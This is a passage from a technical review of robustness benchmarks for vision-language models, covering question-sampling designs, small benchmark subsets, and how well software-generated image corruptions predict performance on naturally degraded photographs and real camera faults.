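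M-VQA Challenge appears to use an incomplete design, applying each corruption type at only one level per image. The full design would have 60,000 damaged files, but the challenge has 12,000, which is also the total on its dataset card. The organisers don't state how they assigned the levels, but if they spread them evenly, each type has 80 images at each level. If the flip rates match those of high-severity corruptions on MMBench, the margin of error would be about 6 points for one level of a type and 2.8 points for a type across all its levels.

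The image-quality database KADID-10k is similar in size to M-VQA but has fewer pictures per distortion type and more versions of each. *Regression-free Blind Image Quality Assessment with Content-Distortion Consistency* (2023) lists 81 originals, 25 distortion types and 10,125 distorted images, which means every original appears with every type at five levels. Each type therefore has 405 files from only 81 pictures. If a VQA test used this layout and flips at different levels of one picture had a correlation of 0.5, the 405 files would be equivalent to about 135 independent ones. M-VQA has 400 files per type from 400 pictures, so it should measure the average harm of a type better, while the KADID-10k layout is better for tracing how harm grows with severity.

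### Screening first, confirming later

If the tester doesn't know in advance which conditions matter, a small run can find the candidates and a larger one can measure them. One version for MMBench costs about the same as running 133 conditions and the clean images on 869 questions:

| Stage | Questions | Runs per question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 300 | 133 conditions and clean | 40,200 |
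| Confirmation | 4,000 new ones | 18 conditions and clean | 76,000 |

The confirmed drops have margins of error of about 0.9 points at high-severity flip rates, compared with 1.9 points on 869 questions. These drops must be calculated from the new questions only, because the screening results for the chosen conditions are biased upwards.

Screening can miss a harmful condition. If a condition needs a measured drop of about 5 points to reach the second stage, one with a true drop of 8 points would fail to qualify about one time in 20, and one with a true drop of 5 points about half the time. The 115 conditions that don't go forward have wide margins of error, roughly 2 to 3 points, so the tester can't call them harmless. This design suits finding serious failures but is poor for certifying that most corruptions are safe.

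Screening every model separately would also give each one a different list. It is simpler to screen a few models from different families and confirm everything that looks harmful for any of them. Saxena and colleagues found that models mostly share the worst failures, such as those under the strongest "upsample". But shot noise at high severity lowers Gemma-3-12B's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 5.1, so a screen that used only Qwen might leave it out.

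### Small sets of chosen questions

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to cut the number of questions. In its simplest useful form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ sets the difficulty of the question, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Once these values are known, a few well-chosen questions can give an estimate of the score on all of them.

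*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) uses this method for text benchmarks and reports accurate results, sometimes with a hundredth of the usual number of questions. As *MINCE* (2026) describes the selection, the researchers fit the theory to the answers of about 296 models, group the questions by their fitted values, and select 100 questions as anchors. A new model answers only the anchors, and the fitted theory estimates its full score.

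Later work found that such small sets are much less reliable for comparing similar models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often a subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, no method got the order right more than 65% of the time for models 2 points apart. With 500 questions, many methods, including random sampling, were right over 90% of the time. Telling similar models apart often took about 250 questions, and at that size random sampling was competitive with the selection methods.

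Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, which compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample and predicting the missing answers by regression beat most of the other methods. All the methods were much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them, a serious weakness when testing new models.

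Choosing questions by their content does not require answers from previously tested models. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) selects questions by the mental abilities they demand, and predicts leaderboard scores from 0.25% of the questions with an average error of 3.2%. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), however, four methods that used only the content often did worse than random sampling when they kept 20% of the questions. A method that also used answers from a few trial models did better than both random sampling and the content-only methods.

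The case for using these subsets in corruption tests is even weaker. They are built to predict accuracy, and models' answers to a question that separates strong models from weak ones on clean images may never change when the image is blurred. Mean drops on MMBench are between 1.7 and 3.5 points, so even an error of 3% in accuracy could hide them, though part of that error would cancel between the clean and corrupted runs. With 100 ordinary questions, the margin of error for one mild condition is 3.3 points. Fitting the theory to drops instead of accuracy would require answers from hundreds of models under every condition, and nobody has published such data.

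Sui and colleagues select the BENCH-C questions directly for flips, but they rely on only three models to do so, which is a narrow basis. When they left one model out and repeated the full procedure, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions were selected again. The selection took 1.14 million answers, as many as it takes to test 14 models on the finished set. Including the selection, BENCH-C needs fewer answers than the full pool of 4,000 questions once four models have been tested, but it saves none compared with 849 random questions.

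### When to repeat a random draw

If a corruption has a random part and the tester makes $r$ draws per question, the variance of the drop in one condition is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{r}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between questions and $V_{\text{draw}}$ is the average variance between draws for the same question.

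A pilot with two draws per question can estimate both the variance between questions and the variance between draws, $V_{\text{draw}}$. Suppose the total variance is 0.05, and the two draws score differently on 3% of the questions. $V_{\text{draw}}$ is half of that rate, 0.015, which leaves 0.035 between questions. With one draw on each of 869 questions, the margin of error is 1.5 points. A second draw for every question reduces it to 1.4 points. Adding 869 new questions with one draw each, which requires the same number of extra answers, reduces it to 1.1 points.

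New questions are therefore a better use of evaluations than repeated draws while any remain, because they reduce both parts of the variance. The exception is a test with very few conditions, where the extra clean answers take up a large share of the evaluations. Repeated draws are also useful when questions have run out, as with a few hundred medical images that took experts months to label. They help most when the outcome depends heavily on chance, such as whether a random patch lands on the object in the question. JPEG compression and darkening have no random part, so a second draw produces the same file.

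Saxena and colleagues derive all the image seeds in VLM-RobustBench from one base number, 1234, so a tester can easily make a second draw of the patterns by changing that number. Even if there isn't time to do this for every condition, it is worth doing for one or two surprising results, to rule out an odd set of patterns as the cause.

### An allocation for each claim

The incomplete design is the best way to rank models with about 115,500 answers from each. It tests each of 3,850 questions under 30 conditions, with one draw and the same assignment for every model. Using many conditions prevents a model from ranking first just because it happens to handle a few corruption types well. If the budget is too small for all the candidates, the tester can save almost a third of the answers in a full run by omitting the low severity level, where 80% of the MMBench results show a drop of at most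 1 point.

Measuring how much accuracy drops requires a random sample of questions, preferably one per image, and a list of conditions fixed in advance. A good division is to test thirty conditions on 3,850 questions and run the no-image baseline on the same questions. If the tester can't name the important conditions beforehand, screening on 300 questions and confirming on 4,000 takes about the same number of evaluations. Neither BENCH-C nor a subset chosen by item response theory can replace the random sample here.

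To predict results in use, the tester should give the most evaluations to the conditions that users meet most often. If each condition has its own questions, the weighted average is most precise when the number of questions for each condition is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its flips. For example, if half of the users' photographs have mild motion blur and a tenth show heavy rain, the blur should get about three times as many questions as the rain, rather than five times, because answers flip more often in rain. One random draw of the corruption per question is enough. Some of the evaluations should use photographs taken with real blur or rain, because more simulated copies can't show how far the simulation is from real conditions.

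## Do the scores predict results on naturally degraded photographs?

Natural degradation is damage that a photograph already has when it leaves the camera, such as blur from a shaking hand. A test that adds damage with software could predict how models rank on such photographs, how much accuracy each one loses, or only one of the two. Suppose three models lose 2, 4 and 6 points under software blur, and 10, 20 and 30 points on photographs with real blur. The test predicts the order correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, but the real losses are five times as large as predicted.

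Too little evidence has been published on VQA to confirm either kind of prediction. The most direct comparison of software-generated image damage with real bad weather comes from a different task.

### Street scenes in real bad weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3, because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then ran the same models on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The score was the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided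 by the total area they cover and averaged over the classes.

The table gives the correlations across models. The intervals are calculated for 26 models, the number of Cityscapes combinations that the paper lists.

| Software corruption | Real condition | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
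| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that software corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. Models' worst scores among the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with their ACDC scores than their mean scores did.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the models aren't independent. Six of the 26 are different sizes of SegFormer, and five are different sizes of InternImage. If the 26 models provide only as much information as 10 unrelated ones, the interval for the mean widens to between 0.25 and 0.94.

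The result for night is weak because the brightness corruption in the ImageNet-C software makes pictures lighter, so the last row compares brightened daytime streets with real darkness. That row is poor evidence about whether software darkening would predict results at night. The fog result is harder to explain, since the corruption and the photographs are both meant to show fog. Frost appears to predict real fog better than software fog does, but 15 corruptions and four real conditions make 60 possible pairs, and some of them will match well by luck. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain.

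The average score can predict real results well even when individual corruptions predict their natural counterparts poorly, because averaging cancels the peculiarities of each corruption. Suppose a model's score under any one corruption is the sum of its general quality and a part specific to that corruption, and that both vary equally between models. One corruption then has a correlation of 0.71 with general quality, and the mean of 15 has 0.97. If results in real weather have a correlation of 0.78 with general quality, their correlation is 0.76 with the mean and only 0.55 with a single corruption. The mean is a good guide to which model is better overall, but someone choosing a model for a foggy port needs the fog result, and the correlation for fog alone might be close to zero.

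These figures also don't apply to VQA. A segmentation model has to label every pixel, so fog over distant buildings lowers its score, but the same fog may not lower a VLM's score on a question about the nearest car.

### How much of the correlation is clean accuracy?

Better models tend to score higher on every test, so scores on software-damaged and naturally degraded images will correlate even if the two kinds of damage have nothing in common. If clean accuracy correlates at 0.90 with the first score and 0.84 with the second, and the two scores share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.76. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate the scores without adjusting for clean accuracy, so their 0.759 could arise in this way.

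Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed this effect in a study of 204 image classifiers. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on the standard one, using ordinary models only. Effective robustness is whatever a model $f$ achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

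Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is standard accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new set. If models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% on the new set, one that gets 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Among the classifiers outside the ordinary group, effective robustness to software corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But ImageNetV2 is a new sample of ordinary pictures, which aren't particularly blurred or dark. The result shows that resistance to noise and blur doesn't help much with such a sample, but not whether software blur predicts real blur. One earlier experiment found that it does, as Laugros and colleagues note, while another found no correlation between the usual corruptions and natural ones.

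VQA tests would face the same problem, since mean corruption error on MMBench mostly reflects clean accuracy. A validation study therefore has to test whether corruption scores predict results on real photographs better than clean accuracy alone does.

### Photographs by blind people

The best-known natural VQA dataset is VizWiz, which consists of photographs that blind people sent, usually with a question, to remote helpers through a phone app. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five crowdworkers examine each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs and counted a flaw if at least two reported it.

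| Flaw | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Poor framing | 55.6% |
| Blur | 41.0% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% |
| Too dark | 5.6% |
| Too bright | 5.3% |
| Obstruction, such as a finger over the lens | 3.6% |

By the same two-vote rule, 14.8% of the photographs were unrecognisable. Of the questions about these photographs, 58.7% were unanswerable, compared with 28.7% across the whole dataset. But only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions were about an unrecognisable photograph. In the other cases, people could tell what the photograph showed, but the subject of the question was outside the frame.

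Framing, the most common flaw, has no standard counterpart in corruption sets. The closest operation in VLM-RobustBench is "upsample", if its software does crop the enlarged images. That crop would always keep the middle of the picture, whereas a person photographing a can may miss half of the label. Nearly every corruption set includes noise and JPEG compression, but neither is among the six named flaws.

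More recent models still lose a lot of accuracy on such photographs. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) asked four VLMs to describe 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. The researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand without knowing which model wrote each one. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

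| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Llama and Molmo are almost equal on good photographs, but Llama identifies 39 of the 55 rotated products and Molmo only 19. Clean accuracy wouldn't have predicted this gap. A corruption test might have, but only if it rotated the images far enough. Garg and colleagues counted a product as rotated if it was turned by more than 45 degrees, while the graded rotation in VLM-RobustBench stops at 30 degrees.

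The losses are much larger than the average drop of 4.6 points under high-severity corruptions on MMBench. But the models and the task differ, so the gap doesn't prove that software damage is too mild. Naming the exact variety of a soup depends on small print, which blur destroys first. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

### Why good and bad photographs aren't comparable

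VizWiz has no clean versions of its blurred photographs, so Garg and colleagues had to compare photographs of different products.

People may ask different questions about poor photographs than about good ones, and this alone can change a model's score. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of colour questions and 70% of reading questions, whether or not the picture is blurred. If 30% of the questions about sharp photographs involve reading and the rest involve colour, it scores 84% on them. But people may hold the phone closer to read labels and so blur more of those pictures. If reading then makes up 60% of the questions about blurred photographs, the model scores 78% on them. The 6-point drop looks like an effect of blur on the model, but it comes entirely from the different mix of questions.

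Filtering out photographs can also hide losses in accuracy. To be sure of the right answer, Garg and colleagues kept only photographs that at least three of five crowdworkers could describe, then dropped any whose product they couldn't verify. This is fair to the models, but GPT-4.1's accuracy of 74.9% on all the remaining flawed photographs doesn't cover the worst ones that users take.

Flaws also tend to occur together. In the same study, 59% of the flawed photographs had more than one. The researchers separated the effects using a logistic regression with a yes-or-no variable for each flaw and terms for combinations. They report that blur alone reduces the odds of a correct description by 88.3%, framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. For a model that is usually correct, these reductions in odds are larger than the drop in accuracy. In the fitted equation, blur lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy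 from about 97% to about 82%.

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and adds a variable for objects that mainly disabled people use. Regression can correct only for what the researchers recorded, so it can't correct for people holding the phone closer in the reading example unless someone has labelled the questions by type.

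### Real and simulated damage in R-Bench

Researchers can also photograph the same scene twice, once in good conditions and once in bad. For *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a wheeled robot took a clear picture and then, as quickly as possible, another with real darkness, glare, an obstacle or a shaking lens. The set also includes software damage such as noise, compression and lost image blocks, for 33 types of damage in all. Each of its 1,485 questions and captioning tasks has a clean and a damaged image. *CLEAR* describes R-Bench as lacking clean counterparts and systematic control of severity, but the R-Bench paper reports both.

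Li and colleagues tested 20 models and five people on the tasks. The table shows average scores on damaged images for GPT-4o, the best of the 20 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. "In the wild" covers the five types that the robot had to photograph.

| Damage | GPT-4o | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.666 | 0.684 | 0.018 |
| Blur | 0.604 | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Noise | 0.613 | 0.675 | 0.062 |
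| Brightness changes | 0.621 | 0.684 | 0.063 |
| In the wild | 0.533 | 0.629 | 0.096 |

People also find the in-the-wild pictures harder, which explains part of the low score, but the gap between GPT-4o and people is widest there. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have trained on compressed and partly masked images and have seen few of the other kinds. The exact scores should be read with some caution, because GPT-4o's multiple-choice accuracy is given as 0.735 in this comparison but works out at 0.778 in the paper's main results.

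They also compared how the 20 models rank under each kind of damage. The in-the-wild group and the camera faults agreed least with the rest, which is a reason to be wary of using software damage to choose a model. Small samples could weaken the agreement, since each type has only about 45 questions if they are evenly spread. But sample size can't easily explain why the in-the-wild group stands out, because it has five types, while the blur and compression groups have three each and should be noisier.

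R-Bench comes close to directly testing whether scores on software-corrupted images predict results on naturally degraded photographs, but it doesn't do so. It includes both real darkness and software darkening, but each question has only one damaged image, so the two can't be compared on the same question. The images with real damage must also come from the robot's own scenes, while many of the others come from existing datasets.

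The severity levels can't show how losses grow either. The published fractions imply 170, 161 and 164 multiple-choice questions at the low, mid and high levels, so a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. GPT-4o's mid and high scores fit these question counts only if the two were swapped, in which case it did better at the high level (77.4%) than at the mid level (73.9%). *Robust-R1* (2025) later reported nearly equal scores for a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the free-form questions at the three levels (0.487, 0.485 and 0.490), though its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 64% to 57%.

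### The case for software damage

Natural photographs are hard to build experiments on. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies where inside a model clean image data can undo the effects of damage. It includes 543 real low-light photographs, but the main experiment can't use them because they have no clean versions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) needed pictures that a model recognises when they are clear but not when they are degraded. Its source datasets had too few naturally degraded ones, so the researchers increased blur, noise, compression and shrinking step by step until recognition failed. Only software allows this kind of control, but the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't cover natural problems such as occlusion.

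Damaging photographs with software is also cheap, because the questions and answers already exist. Chiu and colleagues paid 13.2 cents for each judgement, which took 47 seconds on average. At five judgements for each of 39,181 photographs, that comes to about $26,000 and 2,600 hours of work, not including the work of writing answers to questions.

Some designers have checked whether their corrupted images resemble naturally degraded photographs. *DarkQA* (2025) simulates low light by reducing the exposure and adding sensor noise to the raw image data, and compares the results with real pairs of bright and dark photographs from an indoor camera. One measure of the mismatch between simulated and real noise fell from 14.8 with simple darkening to 3.3 with the paper's method. Overall likeness to the real dark photographs, measured by PSNR, hardly changed, rising from 25.4 dB to 26.1 dB.

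The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* compares 4,913 sharp photographs with really blurred and software-blurred versions, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features of a neural network. The FID is 22.9 between the sharp and really blurred photographs, and 15.9 between the software-blurred and really blurred ones. Software blurring therefore closes less than a third of the gap, so Qiu and colleagues are generous in calling it a faithful approximation.

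Neither check involves a model's answers. Two sets of pictures can differ in ways that don't affect any question, or look very similar even though the small print is legible in only one.

### A study that would settle one use

Suppose a company wants to know whether a corruption test can replace field trials for an app that answers blind people's questions about household products. For each question, it needs a clean photograph, a naturally flawed one, and a copy of the clean one damaged by software.

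Sixty blind participants each photograph 20 products with their own phones. They ask their question before taking the picture, so the question can't depend on how the picture turns out. An assistant then uses the same phone to take a sharp photograph of the same product with plenty of space around it. The answer comes from the package itself, so nobody has to guess it from a bad photograph. Other people check whether each picture still contains the answer.

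The software copies should match the flaws that users produce. The testers use a separate pilot to measure how long the smears are, how dark the pictures are and how much of the label is missing. They apply blur, darkness and off-centre crops in the proportions and combinations found in the pilot, and fix all the settings before running any model on the images. Because the clean photographs are wide, the testers can crop them to imitate poor framing, which ordinary datasets seldom allow.

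With 1,200 products, three images of each and 20 models, the study needs 72,000 answers, fewer than BENCH-C needs for a single model. Most of the work is photography, which takes 200 hours at ten minutes per product.

To test whether the software predicts how much accuracy a model loses, the company compares each model's accuracy on the natural and software-damaged pictures. If 15% of the answers are right on one kind of picture and wrong on the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points. But one person's photographs tend to share the same flaws, and a correlation of 0.05 between them would widen the margin to 3.1 points. The prediction succeeds if the whole interval around the difference lies within a limit set in advance, say 5 points either way. If the software consistently predicts half of the real loss, the company can double the predictions, provided that doubling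 also works for models it didn't use to find the ratio.

The test of the order can be biased because the natural drop and the software drop share the same clean run. A model that was lucky on the clean pictures will seem to lose more on both, which inflates the correlation. The company can avoid this by calculating one drop on half of the products and the other drop on the remaining half. With only 20 models, the estimate will still be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.80 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92.

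A more practical measure is how much accuracy the company loses by choosing the wrong model. The company picks the model with the best accuracy on the software-damaged pictures and checks how far it falls short of the best model on the naturally degraded ones. It then does the same with the model that has the best accuracy on clean pictures. If the first model is within a point of the best and the second is 4 points worse, the corruption test was worth running. If both are the same model, the company could have skipped the corruption test for this purpose.

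## What do synthetic corruptions miss about failing cameras and sensors?

A sensor fault is a malfunction or physical limit of the camera that alters or removes its output, such as a scratched lens, a dead row of pixels or too little light. Most corruption software edits finished image files, so it can imitate how a fault looks but leaves out how the rest of the camera would have processed the damaged signal. Some faults are also missing from test sets entirely.

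The number of studies on sensor damage makes this gap easy to overlook. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) sorted 53 studies by the source of the damage they tested. It counted 25 on the sensor, 9 on the environment, 7 on later processing such as compression, and 13 on a combination (these add up to 54, so the review probably counted one study twice). But the sensor studies tested largely noise and blur, which researchers usually generated with software.

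### From light to file

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a camera into lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image processor. The lens focuses the light, and the shutter and aperture limit how much gets in. The sensor is a grid of millions of receivers that turn light into electric charge. The receivers don't measure colour, so a mosaic of filters lets only red, green or blue light reach each one. The raw data are numbers recording the charge in each receiver. The image processor fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, corrects lens errors, sharpens the picture and compresses it.

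| Stage | Faults that enter here | Usual imitation in software |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and shutter | Dirt, scratches, flare, wrong exposure | Blur or brightness change on the finished image |
| Sensor | Noise, clipped highlights, dead pixels, rolling-shutter distortion | Independent noise on each finished pixel |
| Image processor | Wrong colours, leftover noise, coloured edges | Hue shift, added noise |
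| Compression | Block-shaped errors | The same compression |
| Transmission | Missing, frozen or scrambled frames | Usually none |

Compression is the one stage where the software does what the camera does, because both start from a nearly finished picture.

Ceccarelli and Secci list 26 failures of a vehicle camera, seven of which can leave no image. A question set built from damaged pictures omits these seven unless the designer adds a blank condition.

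### Darkness before and after the processor

If a receiver collects $N$ electrons on average, shot noise makes the count vary by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. The electronics add read noise, with a standard deviation of $r$ electrons. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}$$

| Electrons collected | Ratio without read noise | Ratio with read noise of 5 electrons |
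|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 31 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |

Cutting the light to a tenth lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from about 32 to 10 or less. Multiplying the finished image by 0.1 shrinks the signal and noise together, so the picture darkens but stays clean, with a ratio still near 32. Rounding to whole numbers lowers the ratio a little. If pixel values are proportional to light, a pixel at 128 goes to 12.8, and rounding reduces its ratio to about 26.

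Pixel values aren't proportional to light because the image processor applies a tone curve that brightens the darker parts. With a typical curve, the finished value is roughly proportional to the light raised to the power 1/2.2. Multiplying finished values by 0.1 therefore corresponds to $0.1^{2.2}$, or 0.6%, of the light. A photosite that collected 1,000 electrons would then collect about six, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 before read noise.

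In the dark, a real camera keeps the shutter open longer and amplifies the signal, so a night photograph often comes out fairly bright, but blurred and grainy. The small losses under strong darkening in VLM-RobustBench show that models can read digitally darkened images, but they are little evidence of how models handle photographs taken in dim light. Agnihotri and colleagues found a weak correlation between a synthetic corruption and night photographs, but that corruption brightens images.

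Tests of driving models use the same shortcut. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) multiply finished pixels by 0.4 and describe this as a change of exposure. A real cut to 40% of the light would have lowered the ratio from 32 to 20. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a set of driving questions. Its "dark" corruption is more realistic because it darkens along a curve and adds both shot noise and sensor noise, but it still adds the noise to the finished image.

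### How noise turns into patches

Noise in one receiver on the sensor is mostly independent of noise in the next. Reconstructing the colours (demosaicing) makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated, because the processor estimates each pixel's two missing colours from the surrounding pixels. The simplest method averages the nearest receivers that measured the missing colour. If one red receiver reads 20 units too high, its own pixel becomes 20 units too red, the four pixels beside it 10 units and the four diagonal ones 5 units, so the error becomes a soft red spot three pixels wide. Noise reduction then averages over a larger area, which makes the spots wider and fainter.

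The difference between independent and patchy noise matters when a VLM shrinks the picture before encoding it. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter of its strength. Noise in patches four pixels wide keeps between half and all of its strength, depending on how the patches line up with the blocks. Noise added by software may therefore largely disappear before it reaches the encoder, while camera noise that looked weaker in the original picture gets through.

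Noise reduction can also remove small print, because faint letters resemble noise. A photograph of a price tag in a dim shop may come out smooth and illegible, rather than grainy like the pictures in a corruption set.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a driving model's input frames and labels it "Typical CMOS noise", after a common type of sensor. Noise of that strength may be typical, but unlike the noise in a finished photograph, it is equally strong in bright and dark areas and independent in each pixel.

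### What real camera settings do

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by varying camera settings rather than editing image files. The researchers showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with different light sensitivities (ISO), shutter speeds and apertures, with the ceiling lamps on or off, producing 202,000 photographs.

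They then trained the same classifier in several ways and tested it on ImageNet-C and on the new photographs.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Plus DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with real captures | 51.8% | 55.8% |

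DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort training images with software, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points. But accuracy on the real camera fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance, since the test photographs show only 1,000 different pictures. In another comparison by Baek and colleagues, a classifier trained with both methods and more data scored 61.4% on the manual settings, against 50.2% for the ordinary version, but the extra data may explain the improvement.

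Exposure varies by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest combinations of settings in the test photographs, so some pictures are almost entirely black or white. The average over all settings therefore doesn't estimate what users would encounter.

Automatic exposure is more relevant to them, and it gave surprisingly poor results. ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original pictures but only 32.2% on photographs taken with automatic exposure, well below its average over the manual settings. The camera may have set the wrong exposure because it was metering a bright screen in a dark room. The largest model in the study, DINOv2-g, still scored 84.3% with automatic exposure, so the photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

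Photographs of a screen also lack the shadows and reflections of real objects, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. A later version, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Both sets test classification, and nobody has yet published a similar set for VQA.

### Faults that common sets leave out

None of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C represents dead rows, rolling shutter, dirt on the lens, flare or a missing image. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated many such faults on street photographs and ran six car detectors on the altered images. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100, for the four detectors that use one camera. These four scored between 86 and 89 on clean images.

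| Fault | Versions tested | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched or broken lens | 16 | 82 to 87 | 60 |
| Dirt on the lens | 36 | 84 to 88 | 74 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 5 | 67 to 74 | 21 |

The detectors mostly coped with scratches and dirt, but how much raindrops hurt detection depended heavily on which raindrop image the researchers overlaid. All these effects were added in software, and finding a car is easier than reading its number plate.

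**Dead pixels and rows.** Five hundred black pixels lowered the score of the worst-affected detector only from 88 to 84. Impulse noise looks similar, but it changes position from image to image, while a dead pixel stays in the same place. A real dead receiver also loses only one colour, and demosaicing then spreads the error to neighbouring pixels unless the camera corrects it. A dead row is too thin to hide a large object such as a car, but it could hide a small detail such as the minus sign on a thermometer.

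Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which means they read their rows one after another. Suppose reading all the rows takes 20 milliseconds, and a van crosses the picture at 3,000 pixels per second. The van moves 60 pixels in that time, so if it fills half the height of the picture, its upright edges lean by 30 pixels. The parked cars behind it stay straight, so tilting the whole image in software doesn't reproduce the effect. Ceccarelli and Secci don't include this fault in their list.

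Lens flare, which is light reflected inside the lens, lowered the one-camera detectors' scores from 87 to 60 for the least affected and from 89 to 57 for the most affected. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in VLMs in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They added glare, fog, motion blur and blurred spots of lens dirt to finished images. On 1,117 questions about objects in street scenes, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%, while fog lowered it only to 40.6%. Glare was also the worst of the four corruptions for Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

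Their glare is very strong, however. At the highest setting, even a black pixel 270 pixels from the centre turns white. The glare is also placed at random, whereas the position of real flare depends on where the sun or a lamp is. The same glare changed no model's accuracy by more than 1 point on questions from French driving theory tests, perhaps because models can answer many of them from knowledge of traffic rules.

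A camera pixel that is full of electrons can't record more light, so a window in a photograph of a room may be clipped to pure white. Darkening the file only turns the window grey, while a shorter exposure would have shown the street outside. Real underexposure can therefore reveal an answer that software darkening can't.

### Missing pictures and lost cameras

DriveBench includes lost images. Its "camera crash" corruption blacks out the frames from particular cameras, and "frame lost" blacks out frames at random. Xie and colleagues also tested a set of models on only black images. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving. Each question has three options, so guessing would give 33%.

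| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People answered 93.3% of the questions correctly with clean images, so the images contain most of the answers. GPT-4o apparently did no better with the images than by guessing from the question, which names the camera and the object's position. Its visual gain was about zero, so its steady score under a camera crash is not evidence of robustness. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may use the images better.

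*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that driving systems based on VLMs withstood most sensor corruptions better than systems without language, though still not well enough. Part of that advantage could come from relying less on the cameras, and a run without images would help to check this.

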